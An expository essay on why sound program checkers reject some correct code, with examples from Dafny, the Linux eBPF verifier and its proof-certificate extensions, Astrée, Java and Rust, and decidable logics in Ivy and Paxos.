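# Incomplete Checkers and the Cost of Generating Verifiable Code

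## Why does a checker that never accepts bad code reject some good code?

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a stated requirement on every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The work is commonly split between a *generator*, which writes the code, and a *checker*, which accepts or rejects it. The generator may be a compiler, a tool that turns control diagrams into C, a language model or a human programmer. The checker is usually a much smaller program that reads the code together with a *specification*, the formal statement of what the code must do or must never do.

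If the checker is right every time it accepts, nobody has to trust the generator. A buggy or malicious generator can waste people's time, but it cannot get bad code accepted. People still have to trust the checker and the specification, which can itself be too weak. For example, if a specification for "the larger of x and y" requires only a result no smaller than either number, a program that returns |x| + |y| passes.

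A checker is *sound* if it never accepts code that violates the property, and *complete* if it accepts all code that satisfies the property. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve by rejecting everything, as is completeness alone by accepting everything. Leroy (2009) notes in *A formally verified compiler back-end* that a compiler that reports an error on every input likewise counts as verified, "although useless". Rejecting code that does satisfy the property is a *false rejection*, which people in static analysis call a false alarm. Kalhauge warns in *Introduction*, a set of lecture notes on program analysis, that a sound analysis for rejecting buggy programs is the same thing as a complete analysis for finding bugs, so the meanings of the two words can be swapped from one author to the next.

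Four families of checker come up again and again:

- A type checker gives every expression a kind of value, such as integer or list of strings, and rejects a program in which an operation meets the wrong kind. It needs little help from the programmer, and most of the properties it covers are modest.
- An abstract interpreter runs the program on descriptions of sets of values ("between 0 and 9") in place of single values, so that one analysis covers all inputs. It accepts if no state in those sets breaks the property.
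- An SMT-based deductive verifier turns the code and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for logic combined with arithmetic, arrays and bit-vectors. Where the solver would not find the proof alone, the programmer writes helpful facts into the code.
- A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, lets people or software agents write out the proof itself, and a small kernel checks every step. It can handle nearly anything that a person can prove, and it demands the most work.

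Every checker that never accepts bad code rejects some correct programs. For example, the usual type systems reject the function `fun x -> x x`, which applies its argument to itself, even though it has harmless uses. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) uses this function to show why practical type systems are sound but not complete. A more sophisticated type system could accept it, but no amount of sophistication would eliminate false rejections altogether.

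### Why no checker can be perfect

The reason goes back to the halting problem. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Kalhauge's version of the argument starts by assuming a function `does_halt` that always answers correctly, and a program `main` that keeps printing for as long as `does_halt(main)` returns true. If `main` halts, the function returns true and `main` prints forever. If `main` runs forever, the function returns false and `main` stops at once. Both cases are contradictory, so `does_halt` cannot exist.

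Suppose that a checker for a property people care about, "this program never divides by zero", always finishes and is both sound and complete. From any program P that contains no division, we can build a new program P′ that runs P and then computes 1/0. Restricting P in this way doesn't make halting any easier to decide, since addition, comparison and loops are enough to compute anything computable.

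1. If P halts, P′ reaches the division and fails. The checker is sound, so it rejects P′.
2. If P never halts, P′ never reaches the division, so P′ is safe. The checker is complete, so it accepts P′.

The checker's answer on P′ therefore settles whether P halts, which no algorithm can do for every program. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this result to every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) conclude in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software must in general approximate. *Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction hosted by the École normale supérieure in Paris, lists the possible compromises: a tool may fail to terminate on some programs, be unsound, or raise false alarms. A checker that always gives an answer and never accepts bad code must therefore reject some good code.

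That proof shows that a false rejection exists but gives no example. We can construct one using a program that refers to itself, since a standard theorem of computability lets a program obtain its own text. Let C be any sound checker written without division instructions, and let Q be the program that runs C on Q's own text, divides by zero if C accepts, and stops normally if C rejects. If C accepted Q, Q would divide by zero and C would be unsound. So C does not accept Q, which means that Q never divides and is safe.

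So there is no best sound checker. Let C′ accept Q and otherwise behave as C does. C′ is still sound and accepts one more correct program, but the same construction applied to C′ yields another correct program that it does not accept. Martin Ward gave the matching proof for optimising compilers in a message on a compiler discussion list, showing that special-casing one more non-terminating program always improves the compiler. He calls this the "Full Employment Theorem for Compiler Writers".

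The limit remains even if the generator sends a *certificate* with the code, meaning separate evidence, such as a proof, that the checker replays. Suppose some proof system contained a certificate for every safe program. Then anyone could decide whether a program P halts by running P while trying every possible text, in order of length, as a certificate that P′ is safe. Since P′ is safe exactly when P never halts, either P would stop or a valid certificate would eventually turn up. Halting is undecidable, so any such system lacks a certificate for some safe program. A stronger system may certify that program but will lack certificates for others.

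### Two correct programs that real checkers reject

Nobody writes Q for a living. The false rejections that programmers meet come from more ordinary code.

Suppose a program takes an input x between 0 and 9, sets y to x, and reads a[x − y] from a ten-element array indexed from 0 to 9. The index is always 0, so the read is safe. Interval analysis, the simplest kind of abstract interpretation, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each variable. It records that x and y are each in [0, 9] and computes that x − y is in [0 − 9, 9 − 0] = [−9, 9]. Because that range includes negative indices, the analysis rejects the program. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation*, works through nearly the same pair of assignments and points out that each step is as precise as intervals allow. The analysis loses precision between the steps because intervals cannot record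 that x and y are equal.

A *relational* analysis keeps facts that link variables. Astrée, a static analyser for safety-critical software, keeps substitutions such as "y is x" along with the intervals, so it can rewrite x − y as x − x and simplify it to 0. A more general method keeps a convex polyhedron, which can be any set of linear inequalities among the variables. Both methods accept the array access.

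The polyhedra analysis rejects the following correct program. Again x lies between 0 and 9. The program sets d to 1 if x is greater than 4 and to −1 otherwise, then computes 100/d. The divisor is never 0. After the two branches meet, the analysis has to cover both outcomes with one convex set, and a convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points. The points (x, d) = (4, −1) and (6, 1) are both reachable, so the set contains their midpoint (5, 0), and the analysis reports a possible division by zero. An analysis that keeps the branches apart accepts this program, but the number of cases can double with every further test.

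Keeping branches apart does not always help. Suppose an endless loop starts with x = y = 0 and on each turn adds x to y, then adds 1 to x. It raises an error if y ever falls below x(x − 1)/2. This never happens, because y always equals x(x − 1)/2, so the reachable points lie on a parabola. A polyhedron has finitely many flat faces, so if it contains all these points, its lower edge must eventually become a straight line. That line ends up below the parabola, in the error region, so no convex polyhedron can prove the loop correct. Monniaux attaches an arbitrary counter machine (a very simple model of a computer) to such a loop, so that a suitable polyhedron exists exactly when the machine halts. No algorithm can therefore decide whether a program with quadratic tests has a proof of this kind. He has tried to prove the same for programs with only linear tests, and reports that he has so far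 failed.

The other example has a loop and a deductive verifier. Dafny is a programming language with such a verifier built in. This method adds up the numbers from 0 to n:

```
method SumUpTo(n: nat) returns (total: int)
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
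  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. The two `invariant` lines are *annotations*, text in the code whose only purpose is to help the checker. Without them, the program computes the same sums, but Dafny rejects it. The verifier does not run the loop and cannot determine in advance how many times it will repeat. According to the Dafny guide, after a loop the verifier can assume only that the loop condition is false and that the invariants hold. Without invariants, that leaves k ≥ n and nothing about `total`.

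With the two lines in place, the proof has three short parts. On entry, k and `total` are both 0, and 0 · 1/2 = 0, so the formula holds. Each iteration changes `total` from k(k + 1)/2 to k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1), which equals (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, the same formula for the new k. On exit, k ≥ n and k ≤ n, so k = n and the specification follows. Without the bound k ≤ n, the verifier could not rule out that k had overshot n.

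A loop's invariants depend on how the loop is written. *Setup & Installation*, a lab sheet for a Dafny course, has a sum loop that runs while i ≤ n and adds i before increasing it. That version needs 0 ≤ i ≤ n + 1 and s = i(i − 1)/2, and the annotations above would fail on it. The same problem occurs in Prusti, a verifier for Rust. *Loop Invariants*, from the Prusti manual, starts with a similar loop that also fails until the programmer adds an invariant.

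### In principle and in practice

These cases fail for different reasons and need different fixes. Monniaux distinguishes an incomplete proof system, which contains no proof of some true fact, from an incomplete search, which misses a proof that the system contains. Q has no proof in the checker's system, so only a stronger system would help. The array access has a proof, but intervals are too coarse to express it. The sum loop has a proof that Dafny's logic can express, but Dafny does not find it unless someone writes the invariants.

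A checker can fail to find a proof that it would have found with less precise information. In one of Monniaux's examples, a counter starts at 0, goes up to 42 and wraps round, followed by an assertion that it stays below 1000. Interval analysis computes [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and then, to avoid continuing forever, widens the range to "0 or more". That range is too wide to prove the assertion, although [0, 42] would have been enough. If the counter instead starts anywhere between 0 and 42, the analysis succeeds because the range is stable from the start. The substitutions in Astrée have a similar defect, which Monniaux says led to false alarms on some industrial programs.

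A checker that relies on an SMT solver may also reject good code because the solver returns "unknown" or runs out of time. Monniaux reports that for some of the invariant-finding methods in Z3, a widely used solver, renaming variables can determine whether the method succeeds or times out.

A rejection also does not show the generator which of these problems occurred, or whether the code itself is wrong. The Dafny guide lists two main causes of a verification error, code that does not match its specification and a verifier that is not "clever" enough, and notes that telling them apart can be difficult. An automatic generator may therefore rewrite correct code that lacked only an invariant, or waste effort trying to prove something false. Dafny can produce a concrete counterexample for some failed proofs, which helps.

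### What the generator can do about it

The checker cannot recognize all good code by itself, so the generator has to help. It can do so in three ways, and real systems combine them.

The generator can help the checker by adding annotations. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) derives from Rice's theorem that no prover can be fully automatic on all programs, so its user must sometimes supply more than the specification. Usually this is a loop invariant, which non-experts find hard to write.

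In proof-carrying code, a compiler certifies its output by delivering the compiled program with a proof, which the recipient's checker replays. The checker then never has to search for a proof. The compiler is better placed to supply one because it has the information that led it to generate the code as it did.

A checker can also restrict itself to a *verifiable fragment*, a part of a language or logic in which checking is automatic or much easier. Rocq accepts recursive functions only if their recursion follows a syntactic pattern that guarantees termination. *Software is infrastructure* also cites work showing that halting is decidable for some languages expressive enough to write device drivers. The impossibility proof needs a language that allows arbitrary programs, so it doesn't apply to a narrow enough language or set of programs. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*,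 which presents the design of Astrée, notes that for any finite class of programs some abstract domain gives full precision. Leroy observes that a checker of compiler output can be complete for one particular family of transformations.

### One accepted program is enough

For existing code, the share of correct programs that a checker rejects is roughly the right measure of how much its incompleteness matters, because someone has to deal with each false rejection. The measure is less suited to a code generator, which can choose among endlessly many correct programs for any task and needs only one that the checker accepts.

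For some properties, a checker can reject nearly all correct programs without making any task impossible. Suppose a checker accepts a program only if every division comes directly after a test for zero, in the branch where the divisor is known to be nonzero. It rejects nearly all correct programs in existence. But any program that never divides by zero can be rewritten so that the checker accepts it, by adding the test before each division and stopping the program if the divisor is zero. Since the divisor is never zero, the rewritten program gives the same results, with one extra comparison per division.

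In *Elusive but Coverable*, Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) prove a related formal result in abstract interpretation. They study the programs on which a given abstraction loses no precision from a given starting condition. No procedure can list exactly those programs, but a decidable set of representatives covers everything the programs do. The result concerns precision, not safety. They stress that precision depends on how the code is written as well as on what it computes, so a generator can look for a way to write the same computation that loses less precision.

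However, the argument fails for some properties, such as "halts on every input". Suppose we list all the one-input programs that a sound checker certifies as halting, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and define g(n) as the output of Pₙ on input n, plus 1. The function g is computable and always gives an answer, but no certified program computes it, since Pₖ gives a different output from g on input k. The checker therefore rejects every program for this task, not just some of them. Again, g is an artificial function, and similar ones are unlikely to come up in engineering work.

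The practical doubt is whether the generator can *find* the accepted program. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, translated 250 competition programming problems into Dafny specifications and had language models write both the code and the annotations. In a single attempt OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 11.6 per cent of them past the verifier. A system that returned the verifier's messages to the model, for up to 20 attempts, reached 56.4 per cent. The verifier was the same in both runs, so its rate of false rejection cannot explain the difference. What changed was how hard the generator looked. (Some of the gain must come from repairing wrong programs, not from finding missing proofs, and the two totals do not separate these.)

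### The parts of the tax

The *checkability tax* is the total overhead of producing code that a checker accepts, compared with producing correct code without that requirement. It has five parts, and a generator can often reduce one by increasing another. For example, the test before every division reduces proof effort but adds running time.

- Lost tasks: the generator never finds an accepted program within its budget, though a correct one exists. The number to watch is the *acceptance rate*, the share of tasks for which it succeeds. A low rate overstates this part of the tax if the generator would also have failed to write a correct program without the checker.
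- Proof effort: somebody or something has to write the annotations and certificates, and keep them in step when the code changes. In the sum loop this came to two lines, against five for the executable statements and loop header.
- Lost expressiveness: a verifiable fragment may have no natural way to state the property, or may forbid the language features that the task calls for.
- Slower code: the version that is easy to check may not be the fast one. Of the 52 medium-difficulty problems that Breen and colleagues' system solved to the verifier's satisfaction, only 6 of the programs passed the original competition tests; 44 ran out of time and 2 out of memory. Those failures are not all the price of verification, because the specifications set no limit on running time and Dafny's translation into Python is slow in itself. A false rejection can also cost speed directly. Leroy describes compilers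 that fall back on the unoptimised code whenever the checker rejects the optimised version.
- Checking time: solvers and proof kernels take time on every build, and a generator that works by trial and error pays for it on every attempt. More precision does not always make this worse. Monniaux reports that an exact, seemingly expensive analysis of processor caches made the overall timing analysis of many programs faster, because precise answers left fewer cases to explore.

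## How often do checkers in daily use reject correct code?

Nobody knows the general rate, because a programmer whose correct code fails a check usually rewrites it on the spot, and the rejection leaves no record. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier is the best-documented exception, because its rejections have led to years of bug reports and public commits that researchers can count.

eBPF is a way to add small programs to a running Linux kernel without changing the kernel's own code or rebooting the machine. A program attaches to a hook, such as a system call or the arrival of a network packet, and runs each time that event occurs. Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, describe the usual route in. A developer writes the program in C, the LLVM compiler turns it into bytecode for a simple virtual machine, and a loader passes the bytecode to the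 kernel. The verifier checks it there, before the kernel translates it into machine instructions. One bad memory access inside the kernel can crash the whole machine, so the verifier has to be sound whatever the developer or the compiler did.

### How the verifier follows a program

The verifier is an abstract interpreter. According to Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, it keeps five descriptions of each register's value. Four are intervals, covering the full 64 bits and the lower 32 bits, each read as a signed and as an unsigned number. The fifth records which bits are known, so 01x0, where x is an unknown bit, means the value is 4 or 6. The verifier uses the descriptions to narrow one another. If the interval is [2, 6] and the bits are 01x0, the interval shrinks to [4, 6].

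At a branch, the verifier narrows these descriptions. If r1 lies in [5, 15] and the program tests whether r1 > 10, then r1 lies in [11, 15] on the path where the test succeeds. If the descriptions do not determine the test's result, the verifier follows both paths. It can stop following a path that reaches a point in the program in a state it has already covered there. But it rejects any program, safe or not, once it has processed one million instructions across all paths, counting a loop's instructions again on every iteration. Eighteen two-way branches in a row create 262,144 paths. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a small program of this shape, in which each path leaves a different value in a register, and it exceeded the limit.

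The verifier also rejects correct programs because none of the five descriptions links one register to another. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two stack traces back to back into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes u bytes, and the second starts at byte u and is limited to 800 − u bytes, so it can never run past byte 800. The verifier tracks u and 800 − u as separate intervals, both [0, 800], so it adds them to get [0, 1600] and rejects the program. Interval analysis failed in the same way on the array index x − y in the previous section.

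### What developers do after a rejection

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, searched the commit logs of popular eBPF projects, including the networking system Cilium, for changes that developers had made to get a program past the verifier. They found 72 and confirmed that in every case the original program had been safe. They sorted the workarounds into five classes. (The counts add to 74, apparently because they include two problems reported by other projects.)

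- 27 broke up or simplified a program that exceeded one of the verifier's size limits. BMC, which caches data for the Memcached server inside the kernel, needs two programs in principle. Its developers had to split it into seven, and also had to cap the size of the data it handles.
- 22 steered the compiler towards bytecode the verifier accepts. In one Cilium case LLVM copied a packet pointer with a 32-bit instruction, after which the verifier treated the pointer as an ordinary number. The developers wrapped the access in inline assembly, which LLVM leaves alone.
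- 15 changed the code to help the verifier keep track of a value, for example by giving two cases separate code paths that had shared one.
- 9 avoided bugs in the verifier itself. Some of these bugs already had a fix, but not in every kernel version that the project supported.
- 1 replaced the standard routines for filling and copying memory with a simple loop.

Jia and colleagues also report that many eBPF programs pass the verifier only when compiled at LLVM's optimisation level -O2. The other levels, including -O0, which turns optimisation off, produce bytecode in a form that the verifier is not built to handle. The verifier can therefore accept or reject the same correct source depending on a compiler flag. Their remedy, Rex, removes the verifier. Developers write extensions in safe Rust, the Rust compiler does the static checking, and a small runtime handles termination and stack use.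 This adds the Rust toolchain to the code that the kernel has to trust.

Jia and colleagues searched for workarounds, and a commit that fixes a real bug would seldom look like one, so 72 out of 72 is not a rejection rate. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) started from rejections instead in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*. They gathered 936 reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 of them on a single recent kernel and compiler. They attribute 191 of these to bugs in the program. The other 44, or 19 per cent, were rejections of correct source code. Developers fixed 18 of them in the compiler, 14 in the environment and 12 in the verifier.

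Zheng and colleagues' 19 per cent is a weaker correction to the Rex study than it looks, because the two studies count differently. Zheng and colleagues call a rejection a program bug if the developer's repair changed the source. Most of the 72 Rex commits changed the source of a safe program, so they would have counted as bugs under that rule. Zheng and colleagues' sample also leaves out every rejection that a newer kernel no longer produces, and it includes kernel tests, many of which exist to check that the verifier rejects bad code. All three choices lower the 19 per cent. However, the 14 environment problems are not obviously the checker's fault, and without them the share falls to 13 per cent. I would not read either study as a rate for ordinary development.

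Zheng and colleagues mainly study what developers see after a rejection. The error names the instruction where the verifier stopped, which may be far from the place where it lost the information it needed. One message, about invalid memory access through a "scalar", covers nine different root causes. Their tool, bpfix, reads the verifier's log and finds the point at which, for example, a pointer with a valid bounds check turned into a plain number. This also helps automatic generators. On 75 repair tasks, the language model Qwen3.6 27B fixed 22 programs in one attempt when given the raw log and 38 when given bpfix's diagnosis. Much of the difficulty that seems to come from a checker's incompleteness is therefore due to its unhelpful error messages.

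### Proofs from outside the kernel

A more precise verifier would reject less, but relational analyses are slow and would add a lot of code to the kernel. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, the cover letter to a series of kernel patches, proposed a way round this called the eBPF Certificate Framework, or BCF, which he and his co-authors had presented at the SOSP conference that year. The verifier works as before until a check fails. Then:

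1. The verifier traces the offending register back to the stretch of the path that determined its value.
2. It goes through that stretch again and writes down the exact expression for each register and the condition of each branch taken, without approximating.
3. From these it builds a formula stating that the program takes this path and the check fails. If no input satisfies the formula, the operation is safe.
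4. A program outside the kernel, in user space, passes the formula to cvc5, an SMT solver, which looks for a proof that it is unsatisfiable.
5. A checker inside the kernel replays the proof. If every step is valid, the verifier tightens its description of the register, or drops the path as unreachable, and continues.

Sun's example is a program that puts a random 32-bit number in w1 and shifts it right by 31 places, copying the sign bit into the vacated places. The result is 0 or −1. A bitwise AND with −134 turns that into 0 or −134. The program then makes two checks, skipping ahead if w1 is greater than −1 or if it differs from −136. The next instruction reads a register that the program never set, but it would run only if w1 were −136. Since w1 can only be 0 or −134, the program is safe.

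The verifier still rejects the program. Its signed 32-bit interval for w1 is exact after the shift, [−1, 0], but after the AND the interval reaches above two billion and no longer excludes −136. The known bits do not exclude −136 either, because they show only that w1 has zeros wherever −134 does, and −136 has zeros in all those places. BCF checks whether t ≤ −1 and t = −136 can both hold, where t is the exact expression (sym >> 31) & −134 and sym is the random number. The solver's proof that they cannot has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes, although a person can see this in a moment. The kernel accepts the proof, drops the path and loads the program.

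Sun reports that BCF allowed 403 of 512 previously rejected programs, or 79 per cent, to load. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took just under three seconds to check. In their own tests, Cai and colleagues measured checking times of 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6 per cent of the certificates.

Alexei Starovoitov, who helps maintain eBPF in the kernel, asked why the public collection held some 1,500 files when the paper counted 512. Sun answered that he had produced 1,588 files by compiling the same projects under different compiler settings, then merged those that the verifier analysed in the same way. So the 512 are mostly variants that the projects do not ship, and the 79 per cent measures how much of the gap between compiler and verifier BCF can close, not how often a working developer would need it.

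BCF does not appear to have become part of Linux. Sun posted the patches in November 2025 as a request for comments, and Starovoitov began his reply by saying it was not yet a review. Cai and colleagues, writing a year later, had to apply the patches themselves to a test version of Linux 6.19.

### Paths that cannot happen

Vishwanathan and colleagues addressed a narrower cause of false rejections. Suppose r1 has the interval [0, 15] and its known bits show that it is exactly 15. An older verifier used only the interval to evaluate the test r1 ≤ 10, so it followed a path that no run can take. On that path it narrowed the interval to [0, 10], then used the known bits to raise the lower bound to 15, producing the impossible interval [15, 10]. The verifier reset r1 to "any value" and continued, so it could reject the program because of code that never runs. In one incident, it rejected Cilium's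 valid networking programs after a reboot, and an entire cluster of machines lost its connections.

The remedy is to check, before following a branch, whether any number fits all five descriptions. A set defined by known bits has gaps, so comparing the outer limits is not enough. For example, x10x stands for 4, 5, 12 and 13, so the interval [7, 9] lies within its range but shares no number with it. Vishwanathan and colleagues wrote a function that jumps from any number to the next one in the known-bits set. From 7 it jumps to 12, which is beyond 9, so the program can never take that path. The function takes a fixed number of operations however large the set is, and kernel developers have merged it into Linux.

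With the full check in place, the verifier accepted five safe programs that it had previously rejected, all written for the test. On 5,563 existing program configurations from the kernel's tests and from Cilium, every verdict stayed the same, and checking took 1.48 per cent longer. The unchanged verdicts are not surprising, because Cilium's developers had long since made all 2,229 of its configurations load. Shipped programs are therefore a poor place to look for false rejections.

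### Airbus, Java and Rust

The developers of Astrée, the static analyser from the previous section, could count its false alarms because they targeted one family of programs, flight-control software that a tool generates from control diagrams. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* they report starting with 1,200 false alarms on a program of 132,000 lines of C and reducing them to 11, or 3 on some versions, by finding out which constructs caused the alarms and adding an analysis for each. For example, a digital filter computes each output from the previous two, and its values stay inside an ellipse. Intervals enclose the ellipse in a box, but the corners of the box move outside it at the next step, so the computed bounds grow forever. The developers therefore added an abstract domain that describes ellipses.

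A checker that acts as a gate rejects a program whether it raises 11 alarms or 1,200, so a program must raise none to pass. According to the Astrée project, the analyser reached zero alarms in November 2003 on the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, in an analysis that took an hour and twenty minutes. Astrée would raise alarms again on a program from another family, since that program would use constructs that nobody had tuned the analyser for.

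The Java virtual machine's verifier checks the types in compiled bytecode before the code runs. In 2001 Robert Stärk and Joachim Schmid published legal Java programs that the standard compiler turned into bytecode the verifier rejected. The failures came from `finally` blocks, which run however the preceding code ends. The compiler emitted each such block once, as a subroutine that several places could call. If one caller had set a variable and another had not, and the subroutine accessed that variable, the verifier merged the two cases and treated the variable as unset for both callers.

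Compilers began to copy the `finally` code into each place that needed it, which makes the bytecode longer. Java 6 then introduced a class-file format in which the compiler records the types that hold at each branch target, so the verifier only has to confirm them in a single pass. Java 7 made these type maps compulsory for new class files and banned the subroutine instructions. The main reasons for the maps were speed and simplicity, but they also shift the work of finding the types to the compiler, which already has them.

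One rule that Rust's borrow checker enforces is that nothing may modify data while a reference to it is still in use. Until 2018, the checker treated most references as in use until the end of the enclosing block. It therefore rejected code that took a reference to the first element of a list, printed it, and then added an element to the list in the same block. Since Rust 2018, the checker has treated a reference as in use only until the program last uses it, so it accepts this code.

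Rust's borrow checker still rejects one well-known safe pattern. A function looks up a key in a table and returns a reference to the entry if it exists. Otherwise, it inserts a new entry and returns a reference to that. Because the function returns the first reference in one branch, the checker treats the table as borrowed in the other branch too and forbids the insertion. Programmers work around this by looking up the key twice or using a special library call. Polonius, a replacement analysis under development since 2018, tracks which borrows a reference may carry at each point in the program and accepts the function. According to the Rust project's goals for the second half of 2025, Polonius was still an experimental option on the nightly compiler, and the project aimed to produce a version fit for general release.

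### What more precision adds to the trusted code

In all of these cases, false rejections fell when the code was changed to suit the checker or the checker was changed to accept more of the code. Changes to the code, such as a Cilium developer rewriting a function or a Java compiler duplicating a block, are safer because they add nothing that anyone has to trust. A mistake in a new Astrée domain or a new borrow checker rule could let bad code through. Java's type maps allowed a simpler verifier, but virtual machines kept the old one for old class files, so the total amount of code to trust still grew.

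BCF looks like the best candidate for an exception. Its solver, which has more than 500,000 lines, stays outside the kernel, and the checker that replays the solver's proofs has about 5,000. Once the checker is in place, a harder condition needs a longer proof but no new kernel code. The trusted code still grew by more than the checker, because Sun's first set of patches also changes about 1,400 lines in the verifier, mostly to trace registers and build the formulas. An error in those lines could produce a formula that is easier to refute than the real one, and the checker would then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

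Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the small checker when they set out to formalise it. Two kinds of proof step accepted any equation without checking it, and these made up 7.2 per cent of the steps in the certificates for 361 real object files. Some rules were wrong. One replaces the comparison y·a < x·a with the statement that y and x differ, a is not zero, and y < x exactly when a > 0. The two are equivalent for ordinary integers but not in 8-bit arithmetic. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the product 64 · 2 wraps round to −128, so the comparison is true and the replacement is false. A proof that can equate true with false can prove anything, and Cai and colleagues used the rule to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted for every formula. A kernel running BCF also accepted their forged certificates. Sun's patches offer BCF only to privileged users, which limits the danger,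 but the checker is still unsound.

Most of these bugs are in code that the checker could in theory do without. Sun notes that two of its 50 rules would be enough: resolution, which combines logical clauses, and bit-blasting, which turns arithmetic on words into logic on single bits. BCF's designers included the others to keep proofs short, accepting a larger trusted checker in exchange for smaller certificates. Only one of the 13 bugs is in resolution or bit-blasting, and it is a null-pointer read in the logging code.

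Cai and colleagues responded with Keel, a checker that accepts the same certificates as BCF. They proved in the proof assistant Lean, with help from the AI tools Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon, that Keel accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Keel loads the same 1,226 of the 1,588 object files as BCF, rejects the forgeries, and checks certificates 1.3 times faster in total. The guarantee still depends on trusting the verifier code that builds the formulas, the formal models of machine arithmetic, C and the kernel's functions, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. Keel is about 6,600 lines of C, more than the checker it replaces. The two proofs that connect this C code to the Lean version, one for correctness and one for running time and memory, total about 65,000 lines.

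## What can no longer be said when proofs are kept to a decidable logic?

BCF and Keel accept more correct programs because a strong solver supplies the missing proofs. Other tool builders weaken the logic until the solver can solve every formula their tools generate. A logic is *decidable* if some algorithm, given any formula in it, always stops and correctly reports whether the formula can be true. Whole numbers with addition, comparison and "for all" form a decidable logic. Adding multiplication makes it undecidable.

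A tool that keeps proofs to a decidable logic decides whether one step of a program preserves an invariant, which someone still has to supply. This is a narrower question than whether the program is correct, which remains undecidable in general because of the halting problem. In return, the solver never reports "unknown", and a failed check comes with a concrete state in which the step goes wrong.

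### Exists, then for all

Effectively propositional logic, or EPR, is the best-known decidable fragment in protocol verification. An EPR formula has the shape ∃x₁…xₙ ∀y₁…yₘ φ, where φ contains no quantifiers. It may use named constants and relations, such as `member(n, q)` for "node n belongs to group q", but no functions. EPR allows "some node is linked to every node" but not "every node is linked to some node", because the second puts "exists" after "for all".

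EPR is decidable because any satisfiable formula has a small model. Suppose a formula with n existential variables and c constants holds in some structure, perhaps an infinite one. If we keep only the constants and a choice of elements that makes the ∃ part true, the ∀ part still holds, because it held for all elements. The formula therefore has a model with at most n + c elements. The solver replaces the m universal variables with these elements in every combination and passes the resulting (n + c)^m variable-free copies of φ to a propositional solver. It always reaches an answer, but it can take a long time, because the number of copies grows exponentially with m and the problem in general is complete for nondeterministic exponential time.

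The argument can fail when the logic includes functions. If f maps nodes to nodes, then keeping a node a means keeping f(a), f(f(a)) and so on, possibly forever. With a function from nodes to ID numbers, the process stops as long as nothing maps IDs back to nodes, since five nodes add at most five IDs. Such functions are called *stratified*. An "exists" after a "for all" works like a function, because it picks an element for each choice of the universal variables. The extended fragment therefore allows both, provided that the arrows from universal kinds of element to existential ones never form a cycle.

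### Electing a leader on a ring

*Ivy* (Padon, McMillan and colleagues, 2016) presents a verification tool built around this fragment. Its running example is a protocol in which computers on a ring elect a leader. Each node has a unique ID and sends it to its neighbour. A node forwards any ID higher than its own and drops lower ones. A node that receives its own ID declares itself leader. The protocol must never produce two leaders, however large the ring.

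The obvious model numbers the nodes from 0 to n − 1 and makes (i + 1) mod n the neighbour of i. That brings in arithmetic under quantifiers. A `next` function from nodes to nodes avoids the arithmetic but is not stratified, and the sentence "every node has a neighbour" has its quantifiers in the forbidden order. Ivy's model uses a relation `btw(x, y, z)` instead, which means that a message travelling from x to z passes y. Four axioms, each beginning with "for all", describe a ring:

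```
btw(x,y,z) → btw(y,z,x)
btw(w,x,y) ∧ btw(w,y,z) → btw(w,x,z)
btw(w,x,y) → ¬btw(w,y,x)
w, x, y distinct → btw(w,x,y) ∨ btw(w,y,x)
```

Node b comes next after a if btw(a, b, x) holds for every other node x. The step that sends a message takes any two nodes and continues only if one comes next after the other. The model doesn't include a statement that every node has a neighbour. A safety proof doesn't need one, since a node without a neighbour would send nothing, but a proof that the ring eventually elects a leader would need it.

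"At most one leader" is not preserved by every step from every imaginable state, so the invariant needs three more statements:

- No leader has a lower ID than another node.
- No node has its own ID waiting in its inbox while another node has a higher ID.
- If a message carrying n₂'s ID is waiting at n₁, no node that it passed on the way has a higher ID than n₂.

Ivy helps the user find these. It first produced a state with two nodes in which the node with the lower ID was already leader and the other was about to receive its own ID, so the next step made two leaders. The user judged that the protocol could never reach this state and deleted the irrelevant details from the picture, which left the statement about leaders and lower IDs. Two more rounds completed the invariant. The user's judgement matters because, if the user had tested the first idea against only two protocol steps, Ivy would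 have proposed that no ring with two nodes ever has a leader, which holds only for those two steps.

The finite-model argument keeps the final check small. Suppose a step that delivers a message breaks the statement about passed nodes. The query names five nodes, which are the three in the broken statement, the receiving node and its neighbour. It also names the ID in the message, and the five nodes add their own IDs, so there are at most six IDs. If the step breaks the statement on a ring of a million nodes, it also breaks it on a ring with at most five nodes and six IDs. The ring axiom with four variables needs 5⁴ = 625 copies, which a solver can handle easily.

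### Majorities in Paxos

Paxos is a family of protocols by which unreliable machines, called nodes, agree on a single value. It works in numbered rounds, and a value wins once a *quorum*, usually a majority of the nodes, has voted for it in one round. The proof relies on any two majorities sharing a member, which is ordinarily proved by counting. *Paxos Made EPR* (Padon, Losa and colleagues, 2017) avoids counting by treating quorums as a separate kind of object and assuming that for any two quorums, some node belongs to both. The "exists" in this assumption adds only an arrow from quorums to nodes, which does not by itself break decidability.

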